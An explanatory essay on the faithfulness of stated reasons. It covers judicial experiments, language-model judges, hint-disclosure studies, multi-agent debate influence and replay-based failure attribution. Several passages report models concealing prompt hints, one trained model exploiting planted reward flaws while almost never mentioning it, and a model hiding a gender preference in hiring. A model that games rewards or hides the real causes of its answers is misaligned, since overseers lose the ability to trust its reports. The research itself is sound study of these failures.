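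Spamann and Klöhn varied two things independently, which produced four versions of the case. The first was the precedent that judges received. Some received an earlier decision that defined the offense to require specific direction, which helped the defendant, and others received one that rejected that requirement. Both precedents were weak. The helpful definition had not been necessary to the earlier court's result, and the unhelpful decision concerned an officer in the same organization as the killers, so a judge could treat it as a different situation.

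The second was the defendant, either an unsympathetic Serb called Vuković or a sympathetic Croat called Horvat. The two differed in nationality, biography and attitude, none of which was relevant to the legal question.

| Planted factor | Effect on the decisions | Treatment in the written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Precedent | None that the researchers could detect | Judges generally discussed it, and many claimed to follow it |
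| Defendant | A 45-point gap in how often judges upheld the conviction, with Vuković faring worse | No judge mentioned it |

The opinions therefore failed both parts of the causal test. Spamann and Klöhn also asked law professors to predict the results, and the professors wrongly expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant.

### How far the evidence from 32 judges goes

Each judge decided only one version, so nobody can say which judges would have ruled differently for the other defendant. But the gap does set a minimum. Judges who would uphold the conviction of either man, or of neither, contribute nothing to it. Let *v* be the share of judges who would uphold only Vuković's conviction and *h* the share who would uphold only Horvat's. Then

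gap = *v* − *h*

and *v* must be at least as large as the gap. If the figure of 45 points is accurate, the choice of defendant was decisive for at least 45% of the judges, and none of them wrote that it was.

If 16 judges saw each defendant, the 45-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 30 points either way. Spamann and Klöhn report that a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so some effect is very likely, but it could be much smaller.

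The small sample also weakens the finding about precedent. An experiment of this size would usually miss an effect of 20 points, so the precedent may have decided the case for several of the judges who cited it. And because the precedents were weak, a judge could reasonably discuss one, explain why it did not settle the matter, and then decide on policy grounds without misrepresenting the precedent's role. Judges who claimed to follow a precedent are harder to defend if they would have reached the same result under the opposite one.

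Lack of space alone doesn't explain why none of the US judges mentioned the defendant. In the version that Liu and colleagues describe, judges ticked a box to affirm or reverse and then typed brief reasons as bullet points, yet the US judges found room for policy considerations. The experiment can't show whether they knew that sympathy influenced them and kept quiet, or were unaware of it, but their explanations are unfaithful in either case.

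Each judge also worked alone, so the experiment is evidence about how individuals explain themselves. There was no conference in which a colleague might have noticed that the two defendants were getting different treatment. The judges knew they would have to give reasons, which may have affected their decisions.

### Other judges and other cases

*Judges in the Lab* (Spamann and colleagues, 2021) extended the war crimes experiment to 299 judges in Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. The researchers added a third precedent that strongly favored the defendant. They also asked the judges to set a prison sentence and showed each one a short, medium or long sentence, chosen at random, as an *anchor*, a number that can pull estimates toward it. The effect of precedent was barely detectable. The researchers estimated that it was smaller than the effects of the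 anchor and the defendant's irrelevant attributes, and they could rule out that it was much larger than those effects.

The written reasons differed from country to country, but not systematically between common law countries, where precedent is officially a source of law, and civil law countries, which rely mainly on codes. National habits of opinion writing may therefore affect which reasons judges write down, even when they respond to the same features of a case.

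The effect of sympathy did not reappear in a different kind of case. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters*, gave 61 US federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. They varied the law, its form (a precise rule or a flexible standard), and which party was more sympathetic. They registered their plan in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing the most striking comparison afterward. They found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the decisions and no evidence that sympathy did.

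An opinion that doesn't mention sympathy may therefore be faithful in the accident case, but in the war crimes case it omits a cause of the decision. Readers could not detect this difference from the opinions alone. The law also does not necessarily account for whatever sympathy leaves unexplained. Holste and Spamann (2023) argue in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* that a large unexplained remainder could come from legal or nonlegal influences, and that the few experiments that vary the law directly find its effect puzzlingly weak.

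Students are poor substitutes for judges in this research. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024), Spamann and Klöhn compared 31 federal judges with 91 students from elite US law schools on the war crimes case. The judges' decisions varied with the defendant and not with the precedent, and the students' decisions did the reverse. An opinion citing only precedent would have explained a typical student's decision much better than it would a typical judge's.

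### A precedent that judges followed without citing

China's Supreme People's Court forbids judges to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, except for a few that it selects and edits. Liu and colleagues tested whether Chinese judges use precedent anyway. They gave 48 judges from Zhejiang Province the war crimes appeal and the strong precedent. The precedent was the tribunal's real decision to overturn the general's conviction, disguised with new names and a different army. The table shows how many judges upheld the conviction.

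| Defendant | Precedent weakly against him | Precedent weakly for him | Precedent strongly for him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | 9 of 10 | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Horvat (sympathetic) | 9 of 11 | 6 of 8 | 1 of 6 |
| Both | 86% | 82% | 40% |

The strong precedent cut the rate by more than half. Computer logs showed that the judges spent an average of 2.9 minutes on the precedent and 0.8 on the statute, and about two thirds opened the precedent first. But only 14 of the 48 mentioned the precedent in their reasons. Eight of those said they followed it, and six declined to follow it.

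These opinions left out an influence that most lawyers elsewhere would consider respectable. The most likely reason is a convention about what a Chinese judgment may contain, so an explanation can be unfaithful even if its author has nothing to be ashamed of. Similarly, if a summarizing agent has to fill in a fixed template with no place for what influenced the group, its report will omit that influence every time.

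Liu and colleagues call this the exact opposite of the US result, in which judges cited a precedent that had no detectable effect. But the comparison is uneven, because the two weak precedents made almost no difference in China either, and the US judges in the 2016 experiment never saw the strong one. Only ten Chinese judges saw it, and most of the change came from the six who were judging the sympathetic defendant. The seven-country project, which also used the strong precedent, found little effect overall. The Chinese result is good evidence that judges read precedents they don't cite, but weaker evidence of how much those precedents change their decisions.

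### When the legal findings also change

In *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, Liu and Li (2019) used experiments with serving Chinese judges to study how judges justify decisions influenced by improper factors. After confirming that factors outside the law influenced decisions, they examined how the reasoning changed along with the result. The judges interpreted legal standards and concepts to suit the outcome and adjusted whether a law applied at all. They also found or denied that one event caused another or that someone could have foreseen it, and drew different conclusions from the same facts. Liu and Li conclude that requiring detailed reasons does not guarantee transparency.

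Their results complicate the simple version of the causal test. Suppose a driver injures a cyclist, and half the judges learn that the cyclist is raising three children alone. More judges in that half find that the driver could have foreseen the accident, and more of them award damages. Sympathy may have made the accident seem more foreseeable, in which case the finding helped produce the decision. Or the judges may have decided to help the cyclist first and added the finding afterward. The opinion omits sympathy in both cases, but the reason it gives is a post-hoc rationalization only in the second.

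A further experiment could test whether sympathy affected the awards through the judges' finding about foreseeability. Both sides would agree in writing that the accident was foreseeable, and the researcher would again vary the cyclist's family. If sympathy no longer affected the awards, it had probably worked through that finding. If the effect was just as strong, the finding had probably contributed little. Recruiting enough judges for a second round is expensive, but rerunning an AI agent with one disputed point settled costs almost nothing.

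### Language models in the judges' place

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the war crimes appeal to GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models. Like the law students, it followed the precedent and ignored the defendant. Posner and Saran call this *formalist* judging, in which the judge applies the legal rules and disregards everything else. They tried and failed to make the model decide more like a human judge, for instance by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or telling it to consider sympathy.

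The conditions differed somewhat from those of a court. According to an article by the law professor Nancy Rapoport and a federal judge, the packet contained summaries of the lower court's opinion and of the statute. In Liu and colleagues' version, the judges were given a trial judgment far too long to read in the time available, so they had to choose which passages to read.

In 2026 Posner and Saran reran the car accident case with GPT-5. The outcome depends on which state's law applies. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones* reports on a lecture Posner gave about the result that April. Human judges had reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes of fact or law, whereas GPT-5 applied the governing rules consistently and without error.

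The main results of both reruns concern decisions, not the faithfulness of the written reasons. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary of the first rerun that Claude drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited, comes closest to a finding about reasons. It remarks that even when GPT-4o acknowledged sympathetic factors, it always dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Since those factors didn't affect its decisions, the dismissal appears to have been accurate. GPT-4o's references to precedent would also count as faithful, because changing the precedent changed the result. On these two factors, the model's legal reasons seem to have explained its decisions better than the judges' reasons explained theirs.

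Posner was more doubtful about the general case. In the lecture he said of AI systems that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions". He also noted that models learn law from its "official story", the formal reasoning in published opinions. That training could explain why a model decides the way opinions say judges do, but it could also produce a model that writes convincing legal reasons for decisions it makes on other grounds. An experiment that varies two factors in one appeal can't show which is more common. The nurse-hiring experiment is a clear case of the second, since GPT-3.5 preferred candidates by gender without acknowledging it.

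### A hint in the prompt

Researchers usually test single models with a simpler planted factor, a hint that points to one answer to a multiple-choice question. They ask the question with and without the hint. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues made this approach well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 kinds of reasoning problem, adding hints to the prompts. Some prompts included an answer suggested by the user, and others began with worked examples whose correct answer was always option A. When the hints pointed to wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote step-by-step arguments for the hinted answers, and only one of the 426 explanations the researchers reviewed mentioned the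 hint.

Those models answered at once or after a few sentences of reasoning. Later *reasoning models* write at length before they answer, so they have more opportunity to disclose an influence. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers used six kinds of hint, including a remark that a Stanford professor favored an answer, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and a message saying the model had gained unauthorized access to the solution. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 disclosed it 39% of the time.

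Some switches would have happened without the hint, because models often change their answers when asked again. Chen and colleagues corrected for this. Let *p* be the share of answers that move to the hinted option, *q* the share that move to any other option, and *n* the number of options. An answer that changes at random can land on any of *n* − 2 options that are neither the original answer nor the hinted one, so the rate of random movement to a single option is about *q*/(*n* − 2). The share of switches to the hinted option that the hint actually caused is then

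α = 1 − *q* / ((*n* − 2)*p*)

The researchers divided the raw disclosure rate by α. Suppose a question has four options, 40% of answers move to the hinted one and 10% move elsewhere. Then α is 1 − 0.10/0.80, or 0.875, and a raw disclosure rate of 21% becomes 24%. The correction serves the same purpose as a no-peer control in a debate.

Chen and colleagues found that reasoning was longer on average when it concealed a hint than when it disclosed one, so short answers alone do not explain the low disclosure. Disclosure was also less common on harder questions. In a separate experiment, they trained a model in environments where a planted flaw let it earn a high score for wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six environments it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

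Both reasoning models date from early 2025, so these percentages are a poor guide to current models. They also come from text that a model writes before answering, which isn't part of a debate's transcript. An agent could disclose less in a public message than in this private reasoning, because it selects what to pass on. It could also disclose more if its instructions tell it to name its sources.

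Hints are also unusually easy to disclose, because a model can quote them from the prompt, as with a sentence saying that a professor favors option C. The prompt doesn't state a model's tendency to prefer one nationality or to trust confident language, so good disclosure of hints would not show that a model reports its biases. The nurse-hiring experiment is closer to testing for this, because the researchers varied a feature of the case itself.

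### Planted factors in a group

Few researchers have run the complete test on a group of agents, which involves varying a factor at random, letting the agents discuss the case, measuring the effect on the group's outcome, and counting how often the transcript mentions the factor. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter* (2026) covers a closely related subject with JuryBench, a set of controversial criminal cases with simulated jurors of different profiles and defendants whose backgrounds the researchers control. The jurors' decisions depended partly on ideology and on affinity with the defendant, and their early impressions tended to last. But the simulation stops before the jurors deliberate, so it can't show whether they would have acknowledged these influences to one another.

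Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues planted a factor in a discussion by giving one agent a background in which open disagreement would harm it. But they mainly measured how often the public and private decisions differed, not how often the public reasons mentioned the pressure.

A group version would need a more careful definition of disclosure, because a factor can affect the outcome through an agent that never saw it. In the party-venue problem, suppose an experimenter adds a note to agent B's instructions saying that the answer is 8. B answers 8 and gives the division of $200 by $25 as its reason. Agent C finds the division convincing and also answers 8, which gives that answer a majority. B has concealed the note, but C accurately reports what persuaded it. An agent that summarizes this discussion perfectly will still omit the note, the original cause of the outcome, so scoring only the final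 report would wrongly blame the summarizer.

Voting also changes the size of an effect. Suppose a defendant's nationality raises the chance that an agent votes to convict from 50% to 70%. If three such agents vote independently and the majority decides, the chance of a conviction rises from 50% to 78.4%, an increase of 28 points instead of 20, without any discussion. If only one of the three agents has the bias and the others vote to convict half the time, the group's rate rises by just 10 points. A shared bias is more likely, since most debates use copies of one model. An experimenter who found a larger effect after a debate than in single agents could not attribute the increase to the messages without first checking how much of it a majority vote on the initial answers would produce.

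### Checking explanations against the cards

*TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied interacting agents differently, using Texas Hold'em, a form of poker in which each player holds private cards and shared cards are revealed in stages. Before each action, an agent wrote a short explanation and filled in a record of its intended move and the considerations behind it. Because software ran the game, the researchers could compare these claims with facts such as the agent's estimated chance of winning and the price of staying in the hand.

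Wang and colleagues audited each explanation with a fixed set of rules and a separate language model. They labeled an explanation faithful if its claims agreed with the action and the state of the game, rationalized if it contained a contradiction or an implausible justification or left out relevant beliefs, and uncertain if the audit was inconclusive. Before any shared cards were dealt, most explanations were labeled faithful. Rationalized explanations became much more common once the first shared cards were dealt, and stayed at a similar level for the rest of the hand.

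Checking whether an agent's explanation fits the facts of the game is a weaker test of faithfulness than varying one of those facts. Suppose the pot contains $100 and an agent must pay $50 to stay in. The pot would then be $150, so on the odds alone, paying is worthwhile if the agent's chance of winning is more than one third. An agent with a 40% chance pays and explains that the odds justify it. The explanation fits the cards, but the agent might have paid with a 10% chance too, perhaps because it tends to stay in against that opponent. A researcher would have to give it worse cards to find out.

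A faithful explanation can also fail the check. If the agent wrongly estimates its chance at 20% and folds for that reason, its explanation contradicts the game's estimate but still accurately describes why the agent folded. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their rules provide a reference point, not the truth about whether an explanation is correct.

The language-model auditors agreed only moderately with the rules, with rank correlations between 0.29 and 0.39. Agreement was weaker after the shared cards appeared, when rationalized explanations also seemed to increase. Agents may have explained themselves less faithfully in complicated positions, but the auditors may also have had more trouble judging those explanations.

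One experiment in *TriEx* varied a possible cause. Each agent kept a numerical profile of every opponent, with scores for traits such as aggressiveness and risk tolerance. The researchers changed one score without changing the wording of the prompt and asked for the decision again, with 50 runs for each model and direction of change. The action changed in 26% of cases when they changed the aggressiveness score and 27% when they changed the risk tolerance score. Nearly nine in ten of these changes went in the expected direction, and they had a pattern that did not appear in repeated runs without the intervention.

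This is good evidence that the profiles affect how the agents play, but it does not yet test the agents' explanations. To do that, a researcher would take the hands in which changing an opponent's profile changed the agent's action and count how often the agent's explanation gave that opponent's style of play as a reason.

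## Replaying a discussion with parts removed or changed

With AI agents, researchers can keep the case the same and change the discussion. They return to the point just before a message, remove or rewrite it, let the agents continue and compare the outcomes. Scholars can't run this experiment on a court. For example, Cushman's account suggests that *Adkins* survived in 1925 because four justices followed it as precedent, but testing that would require the same nine justices to hold the conference again without the precedent and with no memory of the case. Researchers can also have agents repeat the same discussion a hundred times to see how often the outcome changes by chance. Scholars can't measure this for justices because a court decides each case only once.

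### Answering again without peers

The simplest change is to remove all the peers' messages, which gives the no-peer control. Hao and colleagues had five GPT-4o agents answer 4,900 multiple-choice questions and then studied 1,040 on which the initial answers disagreed. That gave 5,200 pairs of an agent and a question. Starting from the same initial answer, each agent answered again in three separate runs:

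| What the agent saw | Changed its answer |
|---|---|
| No peer messages | 36.98% |
| Peers' answers without reasoning | 46.85% |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 50.56% |

In the full discussions, half the agents changed their answers after reading their peers' arguments. Nearly three quarters as many changed their answers without reading anything, but someone who read only the full discussions would not see this.

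In 3,277 pairs, the agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone. In 960 of these (29.3%), it switched to a peer's answer after seeing only its peers' answers, without their reasoning. In another 487, it kept its answer at that point but switched after reading the reasoning. In an ordinary debate, the agents in the 960 pairs could also have cited their peers' reasoning, even though the answers alone were enough to make them switch.

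The 29.3% probably overestimates peer influence, because Hao and colleagues ran each condition only once per pair. Their counts imply that 1,094 pairs changed only when the peers' answers were in view, and 581 only when they were not. Some of the 581 may have kept their answers because peers agreed with them. But if most of the 581 were due to chance, a similar number of the 1,094 should be too. A second run without peers would have shown how many changes were due to chance.

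The wording of the control instruction also affects how many answers change. On another set of questions, 8.8% of answers changed when Hao and colleagues told the agent to answer again, and 16.7% when they told it to reconsider. A researcher who used a milder instruction in the control than in the debate would therefore attribute to peers some changes that the instruction caused.

Seeing peers' reasoning also made the majority vote no more accurate than reconsidering alone did, although the debate used 57% more tokens. It corrected as many majority answers as it made wrong. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since two identical runs would also differ on some questions.

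Removing messages also makes the prompt shorter, which could affect an agent regardless of what the messages said. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, therefore added a control in which agents received their peers' reasoning about unrelated problems. They tested teams of ten small models on difficult arithmetic word problems:

| Agents' model | Debate | Reasoning about unrelated problems | No peers |
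|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |

Qwen did better with reasoning about a different problem than with reasoning about the one it was solving. Bertalanič and Fortuna suggest that the unrelated text may have contained useful arithmetic steps. Ministral did worse with any added text and worst with relevant text. The Llama and Ministral results come from only 100 problems each, but none of the three models gained from its peers' relevant arguments, no matter how often the agents may have cited them.

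The no-peer control can also measure how much a group's agreement is worth as evidence. Batra and colleagues ran debates among three copies of each of three small open models, on 2,400 questions about knowledge, values and safety. If the correlation between agents in being right or wrong is ρ, three agents are worth

*n* = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent voters. The result is 3 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. After 12 rounds on questions where they had initially disagreed, debating agents were worth 1.02 to 1.07 voters, depending on the model. Agents that reconsidered alone for 12 rounds were worth 1.70 to 2.10. When a two-to-one split became unanimous in a shorter debate, the group ended with the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. Three agents that endorse the same reason at the end of a long transcript therefore provide little more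 support for the answer than one.

### Answers that come before the reasons

Batra and colleagues also used reruns to find out when agents change their minds. They selected responses in which an agent had changed its answer, went back to the point after it had read the latest prompt but before it wrote anything, and made it answer immediately. The table shows how often this forced answer matched the new answer the agent originally gave after writing out its reasoning.

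| Agents' model | After reading peers | Without peers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

Many of the changes were therefore predictable before the agent wrote any explanation. The difference from the no-peer runs was large for Qwen and Gemma and smaller for Llama.

Batra and colleagues checked whether the amount of text before the answer affected Qwen's result. They replaced the agent's reasoning with a neutral sentence repeated to the same length, and the forced answers matched about as often as before. They then inserted reasoning the model had written about a different question, and the gap between debate and no-peer runs fell from 43.0 points to 4.6. They conclude that text resembling reasoning is not enough to preserve the effect. But the result also suggests that the early answers were not firmly settled,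 because irrelevant reasoning could change them.

An early answer doesn't prove that the later reasoning was a post-hoc rationalization. In the party-venue problem, agent B might be ready to answer 10 as soon as it reads A's point about the food. It might then write out 200 + 5*n* = 25*n* and get 10 again. The calculation would come too late to prompt the change, but it could still be a real check that would make B return to 8 if it failed.

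If agents often checked their answers in this way, some would lean toward a peer's answer at first and then reason their way back. That seems rare. Among agents that kept their old answer, the forced answer already matched it in 97% to 99% of cases. But many of these agents may have had no peer that disagreed with them, so the figure could hide some successful checks. In 35% to 52% of the changed answers, depending on the model, the forced answer didn't match the new one, so the agent's own reasoning may have contributed to those changes.

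### What in a message changes the reader's answer

To find out what in a peer's message changes an agent's answer, Batra and colleagues split the message into its answer and its reasoning. Let *X* be the agent's previous answer and *Y* the answer of a peer that disagrees. They measured the agent's leaning toward the peer by

*m* = log *p*(*Y*) − log *p*(*X*)

where *p* is the probability that the agent gives each answer if it has to respond immediately. The agent saw either the peers' full messages, only their final answers, only their reasoning, or nothing from its peers. The effect Δ of each version is the value of *m* with that version minus its value with no peer messages. The share of influence due to reasoning is then

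*s* = Δ(reasoning) / [Δ(answer) + Δ(reasoning)]

For Qwen, the answers alone raised *m* by 0.59 and the reasoning alone by 1.31, so *s* is 1.31/1.90, or 69%. The answers multiplied the odds of *Y* over *X* by about 1.8, and the reasoning multiplied them by about 3.7. Reasoning accounted for 60% of the influence on Gemma and, on questions about values, 66% of the influence on Llama.

The separate effects of the answer and the reasoning don't always add up to the effect of the full message. They did for Qwen. For Llama, the full message had a larger effect than the two parts combined, so the answer and the reasoning seem to have reinforced each other. For Gemma, the full message had a smaller effect than the two parts combined, which suggests that they overlapped.

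These results are evidence against the assumption behind Choi and colleagues' theorem that agents count answers and ignore arguments. But *s* probably overstates the influence of arguments, because the researchers removed only the line that stated the final answer. Agent A's remaining reasoning would still show that the two venues cost the same at ten guests, so a reader could take the answer from it without following the argument.

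An experiment by Hao and colleagues avoids this problem by keeping one peer's wrong answer fixed and varying what came with it. The 500 cases were based on questions where GPT-4o agents had appeared to abandon a correct answer after reading peers' reasoning, so the rates are higher than they would be in an ordinary debate.

| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
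| Wrong answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| With a statement that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| With general text that doesn't address the problem | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| With plausible but wrong reasoning about the question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

All three models adopted the wrong answer most often when it came with reasoning about the question. But GPT-4o also adopted it more often when the accompanying text did nothing to solve the question, while the same text made DeepSeek less likely to adopt it. A GPT-4o agent that credits a peer's argument might therefore have been swayed partly because the message seemed to contain an argument. The last three versions of the message also differed in length by about 100 tokens or more, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning quality.

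Reasoning that an agent reads can therefore change its answer even when the reasoning it then writes has no effect on that answer. When an agent changes its mind, the messages just before the change are usually better evidence of the cause than the explanation that follows. If B switches to 10 after reading A's point about the food, a researcher should first test A's message by removing that point. B's explanation may be accurate, but B might have written it after its answer was already settled.

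The label on a message also affects its influence. Batra and colleagues swapped an agent's previous response with a peer's, so the peer's text appeared under the agent's own label. This made the answer in that text 2.1 to 3.7 times as likely relative to the alternative, depending on the model. Moving the text elsewhere in the prompt had almost no effect.

The description of the peer also influenced all three models, which gave more weight to its record on similar questions than to whether it was a professor or a member of the public. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. Batra and colleagues measured answers but not explanations, so their experiment doesn't show whether agents would acknowledge these influences. An agent that cited only the content of the message would omit part of what influenced its answer.

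### When two peers make the same argument

The usual way to measure one message's contribution is to delete it and see how much the outcome changes. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, a survey of methods for evaluating agents, give the general form. Applied to a message *i*, it is

Δ*U*(*i*) = *U*(discussion) − *U*(discussion without *i*)

Here *U* is the value of the outcome. To explain why a group answered 10, a researcher can set *U* to 1 if the group answers 10 and to 0 otherwise.

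Like erasure, the method that Jacovi and Goldberg described, this measure fails when two messages have the same effect. Suppose two peers tell agent B that it forgot the food, and either message would be enough to make the group answer 10. Deleting only one leaves *U* at 1, so each message has a measured effect of zero, even though the group would have answered 8 if both were deleted. Such duplication is probably common, because in most debates all the agents are copies of one model.

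The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, avoids the problem by averaging a message's contribution over every order in which the messages could be added. *SAVOIR* (2026) uses it to assign credit to remarks in a conversation. Here, whichever peer's message is added first gets all the credit for changing the group's answer, and the other gets none. Each message comes first in half of the orders, so each has a value of (1 + 0)/2, or one half.

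For *n* messages, let *v*(*S*) be the value of the outcome when only the messages in the set *S* are present. The Shapley value of message *i* is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum covers every set *S* of the other messages. The values add up to the total effect of all the messages, and a message that never makes a difference gets zero. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of three agents that submit the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Deleting any one of them costs nothing, but the Shapley value gives each a third of the 14 points.

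The Shapley value can hide a difference that deletion reveals. Compare the case above with one in which B needs both messages before it changes its answer:

| | Either message is enough | Both messages are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome with neither message | 0 | 0 |
| Outcome with one message | 1 | 0 |
| Outcome with both messages | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of deleting one message | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each message | ½ | ½ |

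To prevent the outcome, a developer could remove either message if both were needed, but would have to remove both if either was enough. The Shapley values are the same in both cases, so the developer would need the deletion results to tell them apart. A written explanation should also specify which case applies, for example that two peers independently raised the cost of food and that either would have persuaded B.

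Computing Shapley values exactly requires replaying the discussion with every possible set of messages. If three agents write three messages each, there are 512 sets, and a researcher would have to run each one many times. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, estimates the values from a random sample of the orders in which steps can be added. In an artificial test where two steps together caused a failure, the correct total effect was 0.91, and the method assigned 0.44 to one step and 0.45 to the other. Shah's numerical tests use artificial systems with known causes, so they don't show how well the method works on real discussions.

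### Keeping or rewriting what came next

After deleting a message, a researcher has to decide what to do with the messages that followed it. Keeping them isolates the deleted message's direct effect on a later reader, but can leave an incoherent record. For example, if the researcher deletes agent A's initial answer and keeps everything else, B next accepts a point about food that nobody has made. Letting the agents write new messages avoids this and captures indirect effects, such as A persuading B and B then persuading C, but the discussion may go in a completely different direction.

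*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) compares games played with and without messages between agents. Pairs of agents played simple games for ten rounds, choosing one of two actions each time. In some runs, they first exchanged non-binding, one-sentence messages about the coming round. Averaged over four small models, agents changed their action between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them.

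Lorè and colleagues then replayed recorded games, keeping the earlier rounds fixed and changing only the latest message. For one model, Granite 3.3 8B, exchanging messages throughout the game had reduced switching by 73.5 points, but changing only the latest message made almost no difference. They think the effect probably built up over the game or came partly from the agents' own earlier messages. A researcher who had replayed only single messages would have wrongly concluded that talk did not affect how Granite played.

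The partner's latest message did affect Qwen 2.5 7B, reducing its expected rate of switching by 12.9 points compared with no message. The agent's own message had a similar effect when the researchers presented it as the partner's, reducing switching by 13.1 points. The partner's message reduced switching by only 4.4 points when they presented it as the agent's own. Qwen was therefore responding partly to who seemed to be speaking, so an explanation based only on the partner's words would be incomplete.

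Shah points out another difficulty with rewriting everything after a change. Suppose a three-step run fails only because of a bad choice at step 2, which the agent makes half the time. Rerunning from either step 1 or step 2 gives the agent a new chance at step 2, so the failure rate falls from 100% to 50% in both cases. Step 1 therefore looks as important as step 2, even though nothing went wrong at step 1. Shah's solution is to blame the latest step from which a rerun still makes a measurable difference. Rerunning from step 3 comes too late to help, so the rule correctly selects step 2.

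### Replacements that no agent would write

A replacement message can affect a discussion just by being strange. Lorè and colleagues tested unrelated text formatted as if it came from the partner, and all four models switched more than they did with no message. For Qwen, the partner's real message looks 21.1 points better than the unrelated text but only 12.9 points better than no message. The other 8.2 points come from the harm done by the unrelated text.

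Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, reduced this problem by borrowing real messages from other runs. Their agents exchanged internal numerical representations instead of text. The researchers replaced the sender's message with one it had produced for a different problem, of about the same length. They could then separate the effect of receiving any message from the effect of its specific content:

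| Receiving model and task | Total change in accuracy | Effect of a message about another problem | Added effect of the right content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, arithmetic word problems | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic word problems | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, competition mathematics | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |

All figures are in percentage points. In the first row, communication seems to have had almost no overall effect, but the content helped and receiving any message did harm. In the third row, more than half the improvement remained when the message was about the wrong problem. The samples had 100 problems or fewer, and the effects for Qwen3-8B are uncertain, but the same method could be useful for transcripts because it would show whether a peer's message helped through its argument or by prompting the agent to work through the problem again.

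A researcher can also get a natural replacement by asking the same agent to write its message again. Shah reruns steps this way instead of inserting text. But an agent that finds an argument persuasive will probably repeat it. If A mentions the food every time it rewrites its message, the outcome will stay the same, and A's argument will seem to have had no effect. The rerun tests whether it mattered which version A happened to write. To test the argument itself, a researcher would need versions that leave out the food but otherwise resemble what A would write.

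### How many reruns are enough

Two runs of the same discussion can end differently even when nothing has changed. Hao and colleagues sent GPT-4o identical requests three times, with no peers involved, and 22.4% of the pairs of answers to the same question disagreed. Setting a model's temperature to zero removes deliberate randomness from its choice of words, but Shah notes that the output of commercial services can still vary because of rounding errors and the way they process requests in batches. In Shah's tests, a model running alone on a local computer with a fixed random seed produced identical output each time.

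A single rerun is weak evidence of whether a message mattered. Suppose a message raises the chance that a group approves a loan from 60% to 80%. If a researcher deletes the message and reruns the discussion once, there is a 60% chance that the group will still approve the loan, making the message seem irrelevant. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting this difference, the researcher would need about 80 runs with the message and 80 without it.

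The comparison should also include a rerun in which nothing changes, which *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) calls a placebo. Canale and Soulis restore a failed run to an earlier step, insert a different action and let the agent continue five times. They also do this five times with the agent's original action inserted at the same point. The effect of the new action is the difference between the two success rates, so it doesn't include recoveries that would have happened anyway.

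### Finding the step that caused a failure

Developers use these methods mainly to find out why a group of agents failed. *ReCast* (2026) defines a *decisive error* as a step that, if corrected, would lead to success when the system continued from there, and treats the earliest such step as the root cause. This is a causal definition, but many methods for finding these errors never rerun the discussion. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, has a model judge whether a correction would have worked. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step and reruns what follows, although it sometimes predicts the outcome of a repair instead of testing it.

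Models that only read the record are not very accurate at finding the step that decided a failure. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on Who&When, a collection of 184 failed multi-agent runs, each labeled with its decisive step. The table gives the share of decisive steps each method identified correctly, averaged over six models.

| Method | 126 shorter runs | 58 longer runs |
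|---|---|---|
| Show a model the whole record and ask | 20.77% | 3.74% |
| Best earlier method | 32.28% | 16.67% |
| DCFA | 44.79% | 20.69% |

DCFA maps how steps depend on one another, then has a model predict the result of correcting them. Although it was given the correct final answer, it missed the labeled step in more than half of the shorter runs and about four fifths of the longer ones, which averaged about 52 steps. A person or model that reads a long transcript and confidently names the turning point is therefore likely to be wrong.

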